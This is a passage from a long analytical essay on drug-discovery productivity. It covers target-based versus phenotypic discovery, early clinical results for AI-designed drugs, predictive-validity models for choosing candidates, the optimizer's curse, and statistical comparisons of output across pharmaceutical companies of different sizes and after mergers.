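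Some drugs do not fit neatly into either category. The project that produced ezetimibe, which lowers cholesterol, began as target-based, but the researchers then noticed that their lead compound worked in animals by a different mechanism. The cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor acts on a known faulty protein, but its discoverers found it by measuring what that protein did in living cells. Some researchers call it phenotypic, while Eder and colleagues leave it out of their eight phenotypic discoveries.

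### The effect of long delays

Drug discovery takes so long that the number of approvals reflects the methods of an earlier generation. Eder and colleagues found a median of 22 years from the first publication about the target, the type of compound or the idea for the treatment to approval. A typical drug approved in 2003 therefore goes back to about 1981, before companies had industrial-scale gene cloning or screening robots. Of the 33 drugs whose discovery began without a target, 29 originated before 1985.

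Swinney and Anthony thought this explanation weak, because the running totals for the two methods showed no strong sign of a lag over the ten years they studied. The five extra years make it more convincing, because they added 46 of the 113 drugs, most of them from target-based research. Even so, Eder and colleagues found no statistically significant trend in favour of either method over the whole period.

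Target-based drugs also took a median of eight years to get from patent to approval, half as long as the others. Part of this difference may be an illusion, because when a method is new, its quick successes reach the market first and its slow ones have not yet been counted.

Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents from the past 150 years and concluded that only 9.4 percent of approved small-molecule drugs came from target-based tests. This figure depends heavily on his definitions. Forbes, in *Targeted drug discovery*, a summary published by a laboratory supplier, explains that Sadri dates a drug's origin to when somebody first connected its class of compounds with a medical effect. If a company found a new beta blocker today by testing compounds on the isolated receptor, the drug would count as phenotypic, because Black discovered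 the class in heart tissue.

By Sadri's definitions, the first target-based drug reached the market only in 1995, so his total also includes decades of drugs that could not have come from the method. The result changes if each drug is classified by how it was itself discovered. Of 164 drugs that followed an existing one, Swinney and Anthony traced 83 to target-based research and 30 to phenotypic tests. Knowing the target helps a great deal once someone has shown that acting on it treats the disease.

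Sadri also argues that target-based drugs often owe part of their effect to proteins other than their target. Donepezil, an Alzheimer's drug designed to block one enzyme, has up to 40 proposed mechanisms. He thinks researchers unknowingly selected for these extra effects by observing what compounds did in animals and people. He may be right, but every approved drug has gone through such tests, so his argument makes it hard to say which method deserves credit for any of them.

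None of these studies counts the failures. If companies spent four times as much on target-based projects as on the alternatives, 45 successes against 32 would be a poor result for target-based projects. If they spent half as much, it would be a very good one. Nobody has reliable figures for that spending, so we can't tell from counts of successful drugs which method is more productive.

Of the 45 small-molecule drugs that Eder and colleagues classed as target-based, only 18 began with high-throughput screening, the automated testing of very large collections of compounds. Another 18 began with compounds already known to act on the same target or a related one, and six with rational design, usually based on a substance that the target normally acts on. Mass screening was the starting point for about one in six of all the first-in-class drugs approved in those 15 years. That is a useful contribution,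 but much smaller than one would expect from a method meant to replace the older ones.

### Where targets have worked

Biologics are the best evidence in favour of choosing a target first. An antibody is useful because it attaches to one particular protein, so its makers usually have to know which protein to target. Bevacizumab, a cancer drug, blocks a protein called VEGF that tumours use to grow blood vessels. Scientists purified VEGF in 1983 and cloned its gene in 1989, and without that work nobody could have set out to make the antibody.

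Targeted cancer drugs have a similar history. In 1960 researchers found an abnormal chromosome in the blood cells of people with one type of leukaemia, and by 1985 others had shown that it produces a faulty enzyme that makes the cells multiply. Imatinib, which the FDA approved in 2001, blocks that enzyme. It turned a disease that usually killed patients within a few years into one that most can live with. Swinney and Anthony traced five first-in-class small molecules for cancer to target-based discovery and three to phenotypic screening. For diseases of the brain and nervous system, the counts were one and seven. These numbers are small, but they fit what biologists knew about the causes of each group of diseases.

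Drug companies had even better evidence from the gene PCSK9. In 2003 scientists found that some mutations in it cause very high cholesterol. Other scientists then found that people born with a disabled copy have very low cholesterol and are protected from heart disease. Companies could see the lifelong effects of blocking the gene's protein before they had made any drug, and regulators approved antibodies against it in 2015. Like the companies behind many failures, these companies worked on a single molecular target, but they had evidence from people that it was the right one.

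### AI-designed drugs

AI is the newest way to produce candidates cheaply. A model can propose compounds, predict which will bind to a target and estimate how the body will handle them, so chemists need to make far fewer. Whether this leads to more medicines depends on why drugs fail. Kannt and Wieland separate technical risk, the risk of not finding a compound with the right properties, from translational risk, the risk that even a perfect compound won't help patients because the target or the disease model was wrong. A company can reduce technical risk by making and testing more molecules, but it can reduce translational risk only by learning more about the disease.

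*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) gives an early count that fits this distinction. Among AI-discovered drugs that had completed the relevant phase, 21 of 24 succeeded in Phase I and four of ten in Phase II.

In the cost example from the first section, 60 percent of drugs pass Phase I and 35 percent of those pass Phase II. If AI-discovered drugs had the same odds, 21 or more successes out of 24 in Phase I would occur only about one time in 300, while four or more out of ten in Phase II would occur about half the time. Whether people tolerate a drug in Phase I depends heavily on its chemistry, while success in Phase II also requires the right target. The Phase I result may slightly overstate AI's advantage, because a small company with one or two drugs has strong reasons to continue where a large one would stop.

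The same cost example gives a rough value for better chemistry. The table adds the $474m per approved drug that companies spend before human trials, and assumes the remaining success rates stay the same.

| Change | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials | Cost per approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | $1,526m |
| Spending before trials falls by half | 12 | $1,289m |
| Phase I success rises from 60 to 87.5% | 17.5 | $1,304m |
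| Phase II success rises from 35 to 51% | 17.5 | $1,201m |

The improvements in Phase I and Phase II yield the same number of drugs, but the Phase II improvement is worth more because the company still catches as many failures before paying for Phase II trials. Cheaper early research and the better Phase I rate would together cut the cost by 25 percent, to $1,141m. Any company would welcome that saving, but at the pace of Eroom's law, rising costs cancelled out a gain of that size in under four years.

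Results from later trials are mixed. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a drug for it, rentosertib. The company took roughly 18 months to get from the target to a compound ready for safety studies. In a 12-week Phase II trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 ml more air than at the start, while those on placebo lost 20 ml. Because the target was new, this is some evidence that AI can help choose targets as well as design drugs. But each group had only about 18 patients, so the difference could still be due to chance.

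Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics designed with the software company Schrödinger, has much stronger results. Takeda, which bought the drug, reported in December 2025 that the pill had succeeded in two Phase III trials. However, the FDA had already approved another company's drug against the same target in 2022, so Takeda's trials are good evidence for computer-aided chemistry but little evidence on whether AI can pick targets. By the end of 2025, the FDA had approved no AI-designed drug, and Takeda was preparing its application for zasocitinib.

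Recursion, another AI company, instead used software to look for compounds that made diseased cells look healthy under a microscope. In this way it identified an existing compound, REC-994, as a possible treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. It dropped the drug in May 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. The weak point was probably the test, since a compound may make cells in a dish look healthier without helping the patient.

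All three projects began in 2021 or earlier, with AI far less capable than today's. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what current systems can do, just as approvals from around 2000 were a poor guide to target-based research. In 2026, IQVIA found better Phase I results for AI-assisted projects, which agrees with the early count.

In his OECD essay, Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect in the near term, because it needs good data and the diseases that most need new drugs have the worst data. He told Lubroth that an AI trained on data from unrealistic disease models will only produce wrong answers faster. He is more hopeful about companies that start with data from patients, build a realistic test and only then use AI to run it on a larger scale. He advises several of them, so he has an interest in their success, but their plan does address the risk that disease models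 are unrealistic, which faster chemistry does not.

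## Mathematical models of choosing among candidates

An influential formula for research productivity comes from the drug company Eli Lilly. Paul, Mytelka and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, relate a company's output to five quantities:

productivity ∝ (projects in progress × chance of success × value per drug) / (time per project × cost per project)

In this formula, halving the time a project takes is worth as much as doubling its chance of success, and managers usually find time and cost easier to change than the chance of success. Djuric (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Research*, recalls that his team started from the Lilly formula when he ran discovery chemistry at a large drug company, and his article covers tools that make chemistry faster and cheaper. McKinsey's *The road to positive R&D returns* similarly suggests that outsourcing could cut research costs by 5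 to 10 percent, and warns that companies waste money by starting two-year cancer-risk studies before a drug has shown any sign of working.

However, the five quantities affect each other. Suppose a company replaces a slow animal test with a quick test on an isolated protein. Time and cost fall immediately and the number of projects rises, so the formula gives a higher figure. If the new test is worse at predicting what happens in patients, the chance of success also falls, but the company will not find out for years. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, object that frameworks like Lilly's have no term for how well the results of one stage predict those of the next, though they concede that the text accompanying such formulas often mentions the point.

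### Two tests with the same pass rate

Expected net present value has the same gap. It uses the probability that a drug passes each stage, which mixes good drugs that pass with bad drugs that pass. In Lubroth's interview, Scannell splits this probability in two:

chance of passing = share of good drugs × true positive rate + share of bad drugs × false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of good candidates that pass, and the false positive rate is the share of bad ones that pass. Suppose 100 drugs enter Phase II and 20 of them work.

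| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Working drugs that pass, out of 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Other drugs that pass, out of 80 | 32 | 40 |
| Pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share of passing drugs that work | 36% | 20% |

Trial B is no better than a coin toss at identifying drugs that work. If Phase III costs $200m and rejects every drug that doesn't work, and approval is worth $2,000m, a drug that has passed trial A is worth $520m and one that has passed trial B is worth $200m. Using the usual industry pass rates would give both drugs the same value.

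In *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, Mellnik and Scannell (2025) make this argument with two imaginary Phase II trials, one of which measures something patients' expectations can easily distort. They acknowledge that an analyst could raise the Phase III odds for the drug with the better trial, but the standard method gives no guidance on how much. They also model a drug that starts with a 5 percent chance of earning a worthwhile return. With fairly informative tests, this chance rises to 6, 11, 24 and then 38 percent as the drug passes four stages. With uninformative tests, it stays at 5 percent throughout.

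### A model of scores and outcomes

Scannell and Bosley's model covers anything a company uses to rank candidates before the final result is known, such as a chemical assay, an animal model or a chemist's hunch. They later called this a decision tool. Each candidate has a score on the tool, Y, and a true outcome, R, such as how well it would do in patients. Both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them, ρ, is the tool's predictive validity. The tool ranks candidates perfectly at ρ = 1 and no better than chance at ρ = 0.

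Candidates that score above one threshold go on to the next stage, and those with an outcome above a second threshold are good enough to succeed. The first threshold also reflects throughput, the number of candidates the company can test for a given cost or time. A company that accepts only scores above 2.32 keeps one candidate in 100. If it raises the threshold to 3.09, it keeps one in 1,000 and must test ten times as many to get the same number through.

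Over several stages, the ratio of good to bad candidates changes like this:

final ratio = starting ratio × (TPR₁ / FPR₁) × (TPR₂ / FPR₂) × …

Here TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates of each stage. Suppose 10 candidates in 1,000 are good, and each of three stages passes 80 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. About 5 good and 8 bad candidates remain, so 39 percent of the survivors are good. If each stage passes 30 percent of the bad ones instead, the difference compounds over the three stages, leaving about 27 bad candidates and cutting the share of good ones by more than half, to 16 percent.

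### Validity against throughput

Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, raising predictive validity, measured as a correlation, by 0.1 improved decisions more than testing ten times as many candidates. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good enough and a company selects the top one in 10,000 by score. At a validity of 0.4, a selected candidate has a 5 percent chance of being good. Raising validity to 0.5 doubles that to 10 percent. To get the same improvement without raising validity, the company would have to test about 40 times as many candidates.

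Extreme scores come from both real quality and error. When validity is low, a company that tests more candidates mostly finds larger errors. At zero validity, the top scorer out of a million is on average no better than a candidate picked at random.

The 2022 paper applies this to antibiotics. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes on infected mice and found the first sulfa drug. Around 2000, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 screens against isolated bacterial proteins, each with up to 500,000 compounds, and found no broad-spectrum drug worth testing in people. In the model, the compound that scores best out of 200 on a test with a validity of 0.8 has about a 10 percent chance of being good enough, while the best of ten million on a test with a validity of 0.2 has about a 2 percent chance. But 0.8 and 0.2 are assumptions, and other differences may have mattered. The later companies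 wanted drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria, which are harder to find, and their libraries had few compounds that get into bacterial cells. Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk's chemistry was limited too, and that companies found many broad-spectrum drugs from the 1940s to the 1960s with tests like his.

Scoring more candidates helps a lot when the score is reasonably good. *DrugGym*, a simulation of early drug design, gives a company a budget to make 200 molecules. The company succeeds 7 percent of the time if it makes them without scoring alternatives first, and 73 percent of the time if a somewhat inaccurate model scores 20 molecules for every one it tests. Success means meeting the design goals for the molecule. The simulation doesn't measure whether such a molecule would help patients, which is where Scannell and Bosley think the industry's tests are weakest.

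A higher correlation does not always bring such large gains. In one of Mellnik and Scannell's examples, raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increases a drug's chance of a worthwhile return by a relative 18 percent, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases that chance by only 1.5 percent. Their trial passes 39 percent of candidates, whatever its validity. Only 2.3 percent of all candidates are good enough, so even a perfect test with that pass rate could raise the share of good candidates among those that pass to no more than 2.3/0.39, or about 6 percent. A very accurate test is most valuable to a company that can be selective.

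The comparison of 0.1 with a tenfold change also leaves out what each would cost. Companies know how to buy ten times as much screening, but often nobody knows how to make a disease model, such as a mouse model of depression, more predictive at any price. The result is a good reason not to sacrifice validity for speed, but by itself it isn't enough to show that a company should spend its next million dollars on better models.

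### Adding more tests

Another option is to put candidates through several mediocre tests. Scannell and Bosley model this with a population in which the best tenth of candidates are good enough and each test passes the top tenth by score. All the tests correlate equally with the outcome and with each other.

| Tests | Correlation | Candidates screened per good one found |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9 | 14 |
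| Two | 0.7 | 33 |
| Three | 0.6 | 70 |

The number of candidates needed is 1 / (true positive rate × prevalence), where prevalence is the share of candidates that are good. The single strong test finds about 71 percent of the good candidates, which gives 1 / (0.71 × 0.1) = 14. The paper's list of definitions multiplies by prevalence instead of dividing, which would give an impossible 0.14 candidates, but its results use the correct formula. The single strong test also selects a higher share of good candidates than either combination of weaker tests.

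Using several tests works better if their errors are unrelated. Two assays of binding to the same isolated protein will tend to be wrong about the same compounds. Adding a second test can even lower the share of good candidates selected if it agrees closely with the first but barely predicts the outcome. Scannell told Lubroth that he looks for "uncorrelated wrongness". He co-founded his company, Etheros, after seeing positive results for its compounds in 12 studies of rats, mice, pigs and macaques with very different kinds of nerve damage. Twelve models that fail for different reasons are better evidence than twelve versions of one model, though Scannell has a financial interest in this example and the work has not yet produced a medicine. Independent tests are also expensive, because few candidates do well on all of them and a company has to screen many more.

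### What ranking adds to a portfolio

A portfolio review usually compares tens of projects, not millions of compounds. The same model gives a simple formula for what the ranking is worth. If a project's score is y, its expected true value is ρ × y. So if a committee ranks n projects and funds the top one,

expected true value = ρ × expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution

The result is in standard deviations above the average project. The expected maximum is 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000.

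| Projects ranked | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.62 | 2.59 |

A committee with a validity of 0.5 does better choosing from 10 projects than one with a validity of 0.2 does choosing from 1,000. The weaker committee would need about 10,000 projects to match it. If the true values of projects have a standard deviation of $200m, choosing the top one of ten gains $62m over choosing at random when validity is 0.2, and $154m when it is 0.5. Funding the top three instead lowers the average gain per project to $43m and $107m respectively, but the gain is still proportional to validity.

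These figures assume normal distributions, but drug profits are very uneven, with a few huge successes. A committee could rank ordinary projects well and still miss the one that matters most, and a single correlation would not capture this. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions, and the results were often similar but sometimes different. They also limit their conclusions to early research, where few candidates are good. A committee choosing between Phase III projects, about half of which will succeed, has less to gain from being highly selective.

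### The optimizer's curse

Ranking projects also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose a committee's estimates are right on average and as likely to be too high as too low. The project with the highest estimate has still probably been overestimated, because an overestimate helps a project reach the top. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse.

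The gap between the chosen project's estimated and true values can be large. Suppose ten projects have an average true value of $100m and a standard deviation of $200m, and the estimates correlate with the true values at 0.5. Errors then make the estimates twice as spread out as the true values. On average, the highest estimate is $716m, but the project with that estimate is worth $254m. The committee will be disappointed, although it chose well, since an average project is worth only $100m.

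The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average. In this model, the committee should keep only a fraction ρ² of the distance, or a quarter when ρ is 0.5, which turns $716m into the correct $254m. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the ranking stays the same. It can change when some projects rest on better evidence than others:

| | Estimate | Validity of the evidence | Adjusted estimate |
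|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | $700m | 0.3 | $154m |
| Project B | $400m | 0.7 | $247m |

Without the adjustment, a review favours project A, whose supporters know least about it. Applying historical success rates to every project helps, because it stops anyone from assuming that a drug will certainly work. But it doesn't distinguish A from B. To do that, the committee needs some idea of how valid its evidence is.

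### The committee as a decision tool

Scannell and Bosley treat the ranking from a portfolio meeting as a decision tool with its own validity. A committee that sees only the project files can't rank projects better than those files allow, but it can do worse through bias, carelessness or asking for the wrong information. If its ranking correlates at 0.7 with the best ranking possible from the files, and that best ranking correlates at 0.3 with the true outcome, the committee's validity is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

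| Best possible ranking's validity | Committee's agreement with it | Committee's validity | Expected value of the top project of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

In this example, perfecting the committee raises the gain from ranking by 43 percent, while doubling the validity of the evidence raises it by 100 percent even if the committee does not improve. The numbers are invented, and a committee that agreed with the evidence at only 0.3 would gain much more from better procedures than this one, but the validity of the evidence would still limit the gain.

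Committees often seem to fall short of that limit. The 2022 paper reports that several of its authors had seen major funding decisions that depended on a test's results, although the documents contained nothing about the test's validity. It also cites a review of 28 investigator brochures, which summarise a drug for the doctors who will test it in people. Fewer than a third gave any reason for the choice of animal model, and none discussed the alternatives. Scannell told Lubroth that people who work with disease models usually know the models' faults well, but rarely tell managers that a model is bad because they fear losing their programmes.

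Evidence on the validity of committees themselves is mostly anecdotal. Timmerman Report's *What if you can't pick winners in R&D* (2024) argues that research leaders did not foresee their companies' greatest successes far in advance. In 2017, for example, three years after the first GLP-1 drug was approved for obesity, the scientist Daniel Drucker still worried about the appeal and commercial success of newer versions. Famous surprises are a biased sample, because drugs that sell as expected get less coverage. But they do suggest that committees are poor at judging the rare, enormous successes that provide a large share of the industry's profits.

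### Measuring and raising validity

A company can rarely calculate a tool's validity directly. It tests only the high-scoring candidates in people, so it never learns how the rejected ones would have done. This selection can also make a useful tool look poor. If a tool's true correlation is 0.5 but only the top tenth of candidates go into trials, the correlation among those will be about 0.23.

Small samples make the problem worse. Reliably distinguishing a validity of 0.6 from one of 0.5 would take about 1,000 compounds with known effects in people for each tool, roughly the number of approved drug molecules. Yet Scannell and colleagues estimate that a 0.1 rise in the combined validity of all research before human trials could be worth tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars per drug entering Phase I. They assume research normally returns 11 percent a year. Deloitte's forecast for 2025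 was 7 percent, so the present value of an improvement is probably lower. It would still be large compared with the cost of investigating a few disease models.

They therefore propose structured judgement. Before relying on a model, a team would ask:

- Does it reproduce the relevant biology of the disease in people?
- Do the dose, timing and measurements resemble those of the eventual human trial?
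- Did the researchers use enough animals, assign them at random and assess them without knowing which had received the drug?
- For which patients and treatments should its results hold?

Stroke research shows the kinds of problems such questions can help researchers find. By 2007, scientists had reported benefits in animals for at least 883 possible treatments and tested 97 in people, and only two clearly worked. In 19 animal studies of tirilazad, one of the failures, researchers gave the drug a median of 10 minutes after the stroke began. In the human trials, the median delay was five hours. Anyone who compared the delays would have had good reason to doubt the animal results, without calculating any correlation.

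For Alzheimer's disease, the paper estimates that an expert would need several weeks to adapt the questions and another week or two for each rodent model. It recommends that evaluators give a number with a range, such as 0.7 with a likely range of 0.4 to 0.8, because people interpret a rating of "4 out of 5" differently. Evaluators should decide what a good model would look like before examining a particular one, and should keep the separate answers visible. *Translational assessment instruments for preclinical to first-in-human decision-making*, a review of such checklists, likewise warns that adding ratings into one score hides uncertainty and thin evidence. It adds that teams may end up filling in complicated forms after the experiments are over, too late for the answers to improve them.

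If enough drugs have already gone through human trials, a company can also run them through its test and check whether the scores match the trial results. Researchers have done this for toxicity tests and some cancer cell lines. If a test predicts little and nobody can improve it, the paper advises spending as little on it as possible. Regulators in Europe and the United States allow first human trials of cancer drugs with relatively little animal evidence of efficacy, but some companies still pay for extensive animal studies that are unlikely to predict anything.

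The most ambitious proposal is to find a good measurement first and then choose a drug to suit it. A US government programme called Fast-MAS did this for anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, which is common in depression. Its researchers chose a drug they could show reached its target in the brain, and gave either the drug or a placebo to about 90 people. Brain scans showed that the drug changed the response to expected rewards as the theory predicted. Janssen then took it into trials for depression, but in March 2025 its parent company, Johnson & Johnson, stopped the Phase III programme because the drug was not effective enough. This shows that a convincing change in a brain scan may not be enough to make patients feel better, but one failure doesn't refute the method, since even a tool with a validity of 0.7 will often be wrong.

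### Why companies spend little on better models

Even if small improvements are worth so much, companies have less reason to make them when rivals can benefit from a better model without paying for it. Cancer researchers told Scannell that this was why they kept using models they knew to be poor. Scannell and colleagues use company valuations as a sign of where investors expect profits. In March 2022, the ten largest contract research organisations, which run tests and trials for drug companies, were together worth about 7.5 percent as much as the ten largest drug companies. The comparison is crude because drug companies also own the drugs they already sell.

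Mellnik and Scannell add that the standard valuation method does not include a test's quality, so investors can put a price on a drug but not on the test used to select it. Scannell saw this problem while consulting for companies with new tests. Even customers who believed a test was better could not enter the improvement in their financial models. Academics also have weak incentives to improve tests, since journal editors are more likely to want an exciting result from a mouse than years of work on whether the mouse resembles a patient.

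The 2022 paper suggests that drug companies share the cost of better models, as they already do for some basic data and research tools. Competition law limits such cooperation but does not rule it out. The paper discloses that Scannell sells advice to firms commercialising disease models, so he would gain if companies spent more on them. But the argument about rivals can be accepted without trusting him, because it is the standard economic explanation for underinvestment in knowledge that others can use freely.

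### Whether good models make themselves redundant

Scannell and Bosley use validity to explain why drug research became less efficient as its tools improved. When a disease model helps researchers find good drugs, those drugs eventually become cheap generics, companies lose interest in the disease, and the model falls out of use. Researchers keep using bad models for lack of anything better, because those models never lead to a cure. Suppose five models have validities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.5. If the best one leads to good drugs and companies stop using it, the average falls to 0.43, although the other models are no worse.

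Hepatitis C is an example of the first half of this cycle. Scientists isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells, so companies had no practical way to test drugs against it. In 1999 a German team made replicons, shortened versions of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves reliably in cultured cells. Companies used them to develop several classes of drugs that cure most patients within months. Now that those drugs exist, companies have much less reason to look for new ones with the same replicons. Stomach-acid drugs had a similar history. Many cancer cell lines, by contrast, have stayed in use for decades while most of the drugs that did well in them failed in patients.

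This theory resembles the claim that the easy discoveries have run out, but it adds that they were easy because researchers had good models. It can also become circular if the only evidence that a model was good is that it produced drugs. Some good models fell out of use for reasons other than success. Scannell and Singh (2025), in *The predictive validity crisis*, note that researchers discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and observing the effects. Stricter ethical standards ended most research of that kind. In the 1990s, when resistance was already making new antibiotics necessary, companies could still have tested compounds on infected mice, but many chose to screen isolated proteins, a bad choice of method that a better committee could have avoided.

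A fall in validity would also explain only part of Eroom's law. Most of the drop in drugs per dollar came from higher spending on each project that reached trials, and a poor mouse model does not by itself make a Phase III trial more expensive. The theory better explains why cheaper screening and faster gene sequencing failed to raise the success rate. Companies may have tested far more compounds with less predictive models, so that the two changes cancelled out.

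Nobody has measured the decline in validity that the theory requires. Scannell and Bosley present it as a hypothesis, which they infer from the contrast between improving tools and falling output. A direct test would be to run drugs with known effects in people through disease models from several decades, and check whether the older models ranked the drugs more accurately.

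## Statistical comparisons between companies

Drug companies differ in size, how often they merge and how they are run. If some chose projects much better than others, they should have won more approvals per dollar spent. Researchers have looked for such differences in several ways.

### Steady output at each company

In 2009 Bernard Munos, who worked at the drug company Eli Lilly, traced the 1,222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 to the 261 organisations that had registered them. Merck had the most, with 56, followed by Lilly with 51 and Roche with 50. He plotted each company's running total over time, and the lines for these three were almost straight. Less productive companies had flatter and more erratic lines, but the pattern was similar.

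The data fitted a Poisson process, in which events arrive at random around a constant average rate. Munos concluded that nothing companies had done in almost 60 years had changed their average output. He said the industry had widely adopted portfolio management to control risk, but that it had failed to protect companies from losing revenue when important patents expire. He also found that only about 21 percent of new drugs reached peak sales of $1 billion, a share that had not changed in 20 years, although large companies seldom developed a drug without the potential to reach that level.

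Munos counted drugs without adjusting for research spending. Large companies' spending had grown by about 12 percent a year since 1970, before adjusting for inflation, so a company whose drug count rose in a straight line was producing fewer drugs per dollar over time, as Eroom's law describes for the whole industry. Rising costs could hide a partial improvement from better management, as they could in the industry's totals.

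### How little a company's approvals can show

A company that averages one approval a year should expect five in five years, with a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2, due to chance. If new managers raise the true rate by 50 percent, the expected count rises to 7.5, a gain of about one standard deviation. Even if we knew the old rate exactly, the company would need ten approvals in those five years before we could rule out luck at the usual 5 percent level. A company that had really improved by half would reach ten only 22 percent of the time. It would get five or fewer, and seem not to have improved, 24 percent of the time.

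One approval a year is a generous assumption. Schuhmacher, Gassmann and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative analysis of FDA approvals by top 20 pharma companies (2014–2023)*, counted 176 approvals for 20 companies in ten years, an average of 0.88 per company per year.

Munos had much longer records, but even in these a large change could go undetected. If Merck's rate had risen by 50 percent halfway through his 59 years, we would expect about 22 of its 56 drugs in the first half and 34 in the second, a gap of only 1.5 standard deviations. Pooling companies helps more. If 16 companies that each averaged one approval a year all improved by half, their combined five-year total would rise from 80 to 120, which is nearly three standard deviations. But they would all have to reform at about the same time, and then no unreformed companies would be left for comparison.

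Companies also tend to reform after a bad spell, which biases the comparison. A company that averages one drug a year will have two or fewer in five years about one time in eight. If it then replaces its head of research and the change has no effect, it should still expect five drugs in the next five years, and the new head will appear to have more than doubled its output. This is called regression to the mean.

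### Size and early stopping

Large companies' share of new drugs fell from about 75 percent in the early 1980s to about 35 percent by 2008, according to Munos. But the number of large companies had halved and many more small ones had started to win approvals, so the drop does not show that small companies are more productive. Lowe, in *How strong is the correlation between company size and research productivity*, notes that Munos thought it too early to tell. Lowe adds that people usually argue over whether small companies are better or only as good, and that he can't recall anyone seriously arguing that large ones are more productive.

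Ringel and colleagues found no correlation between company size and productivity in their 2013 article "Does size matter in R&D productivity?", which covered 842 molecules from 416 companies. *R&D productivity* (2014), a summary by the European industry federation EFPIA, links success to more publications and patents per research dollar, a major laboratory in a scientific hub, and long-serving research leaders. The strongest link was with a high rate of stopping projects before human trials and in Phase I.

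Long tenure may be a result of success, since companies seldom dismiss a research head whose drugs are doing well. The link between early stopping and later success is more interesting because it suggests some judgement. Stopping drugs at random would not improve the odds of those that remained. But a company that catches failures sooner, as in the earlier cost example, can improve its record in late trials without producing any more medicines. A company may also stop more projects because it has plenty of others. *Eli Lilly tops new biopharma ranking on launch success, development speed* (Fierce Biotech, 2026) reports a link between early stopping and success in Phase III, and the same doubts apply.

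*R&D efficiency of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Wilisch and colleagues, 2021) finds an advantage for the largest companies. Among 14 companies between 1999 and 2018, approvals rose almost in proportion to research spending, and organisations with more than 14,000 research staff benefited from their size. If approvals rose exactly in proportion to spending, drugs per dollar would not depend on size, so the claimed advantage rests on the few companies above that threshold.

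This result and Munos's straight lines can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Over the same years, a company that spent twice as much as a rival got roughly twice as many drugs, but a company that doubled its own budget over time did not double its output, because the cost of a drug was rising for everyone.

### Small companies with one drug

Researchers get much more data by comparing decisions about individual drugs than by counting approvals. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They separated established companies from early-stage ones, which had less than $30m in revenue and usually only one or two drugs in development.

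| | Established companies | Early-stage companies |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 96 |
| Reached Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% |
| Average share of Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% |
| Share of those Phase II drugs that reached Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% |
| Share of all drugs approved when the study ended | 15% | 6% |

The small companies advanced more drugs into Phase II, but the drugs did worse there. Guedj and Scharfstein blame the managers' incentives. If a Phase II trial costs $25m and has a 10 percent chance of leading to a payoff of $200m, it loses shareholders $5m on average. But the managers of a company with one drug may lose their jobs and the value of their specialised knowledge if they stop developing it. A manager with a dozen drugs can stop one and move the money to another.

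Having more cash made the problem worse. Early-stage companies with at least $30m took 31 drugs, or 75.6 percent of their total, into Phase II, and only one went on to Phase III. Early-stage companies with less cash had to persuade outside investors to pay for a Phase II trial, and were only slightly more likely than established companies to run one.

Another explanation is that small companies take bigger risks for bigger rewards. Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign of this. The small companies' drugs were about as novel as the others, and those that reached the market had lower average sales in their third year ($108m against $204m). But only seven of the small companies' drugs reached the market, so the sales comparison is weak.

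Reluctance to stop can't explain the whole gap. If the two groups had started with equally good drugs and the small companies had merely let more bad ones through, the small companies would have had at least as many approvals per drug entering Phase I as the large ones, but they had fewer than half as many. Their drugs may have been worse from the start, or they may have lacked the money or skill for later trials. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira had already found a similar pattern and attributed it to large companies' experience. More recently, *The endless frontier?* found that biotechnology companies had become as productive as large drug companies at developing projects, so the disadvantage may have been temporary.

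Still, this is some of the best evidence that a portfolio affects decisions. The benefit came from having alternatives and a manager who could choose between them, neither of which requires an elaborate ranking method. Large companies had alliances covering 62.5 percent of the small companies' drugs, but those drugs advanced about as often as the rest, so having a partner with its own portfolio did not seem to help.

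### Mergers

Mergers have not clearly raised the output of large drug companies, although they give one committee two sets of projects to choose from, which ought to improve selection. Munos examined 30 mergers and acquisitions with at least ten years of data before and after each. The expected output of the large companies involved barely changed, from 12.0 to 11.8 drugs a year in total, while that of the small ones rose from 1.6 to 2.6. Of six mergers between large companies, output rose after three, by an average of 44 percent, and fell after three, by an average of 36 percent. Chance alone could produce changes of roughly this size, since two ten-year totals at a merged company that averages two drugs a year will typically differ by about 30 percent.

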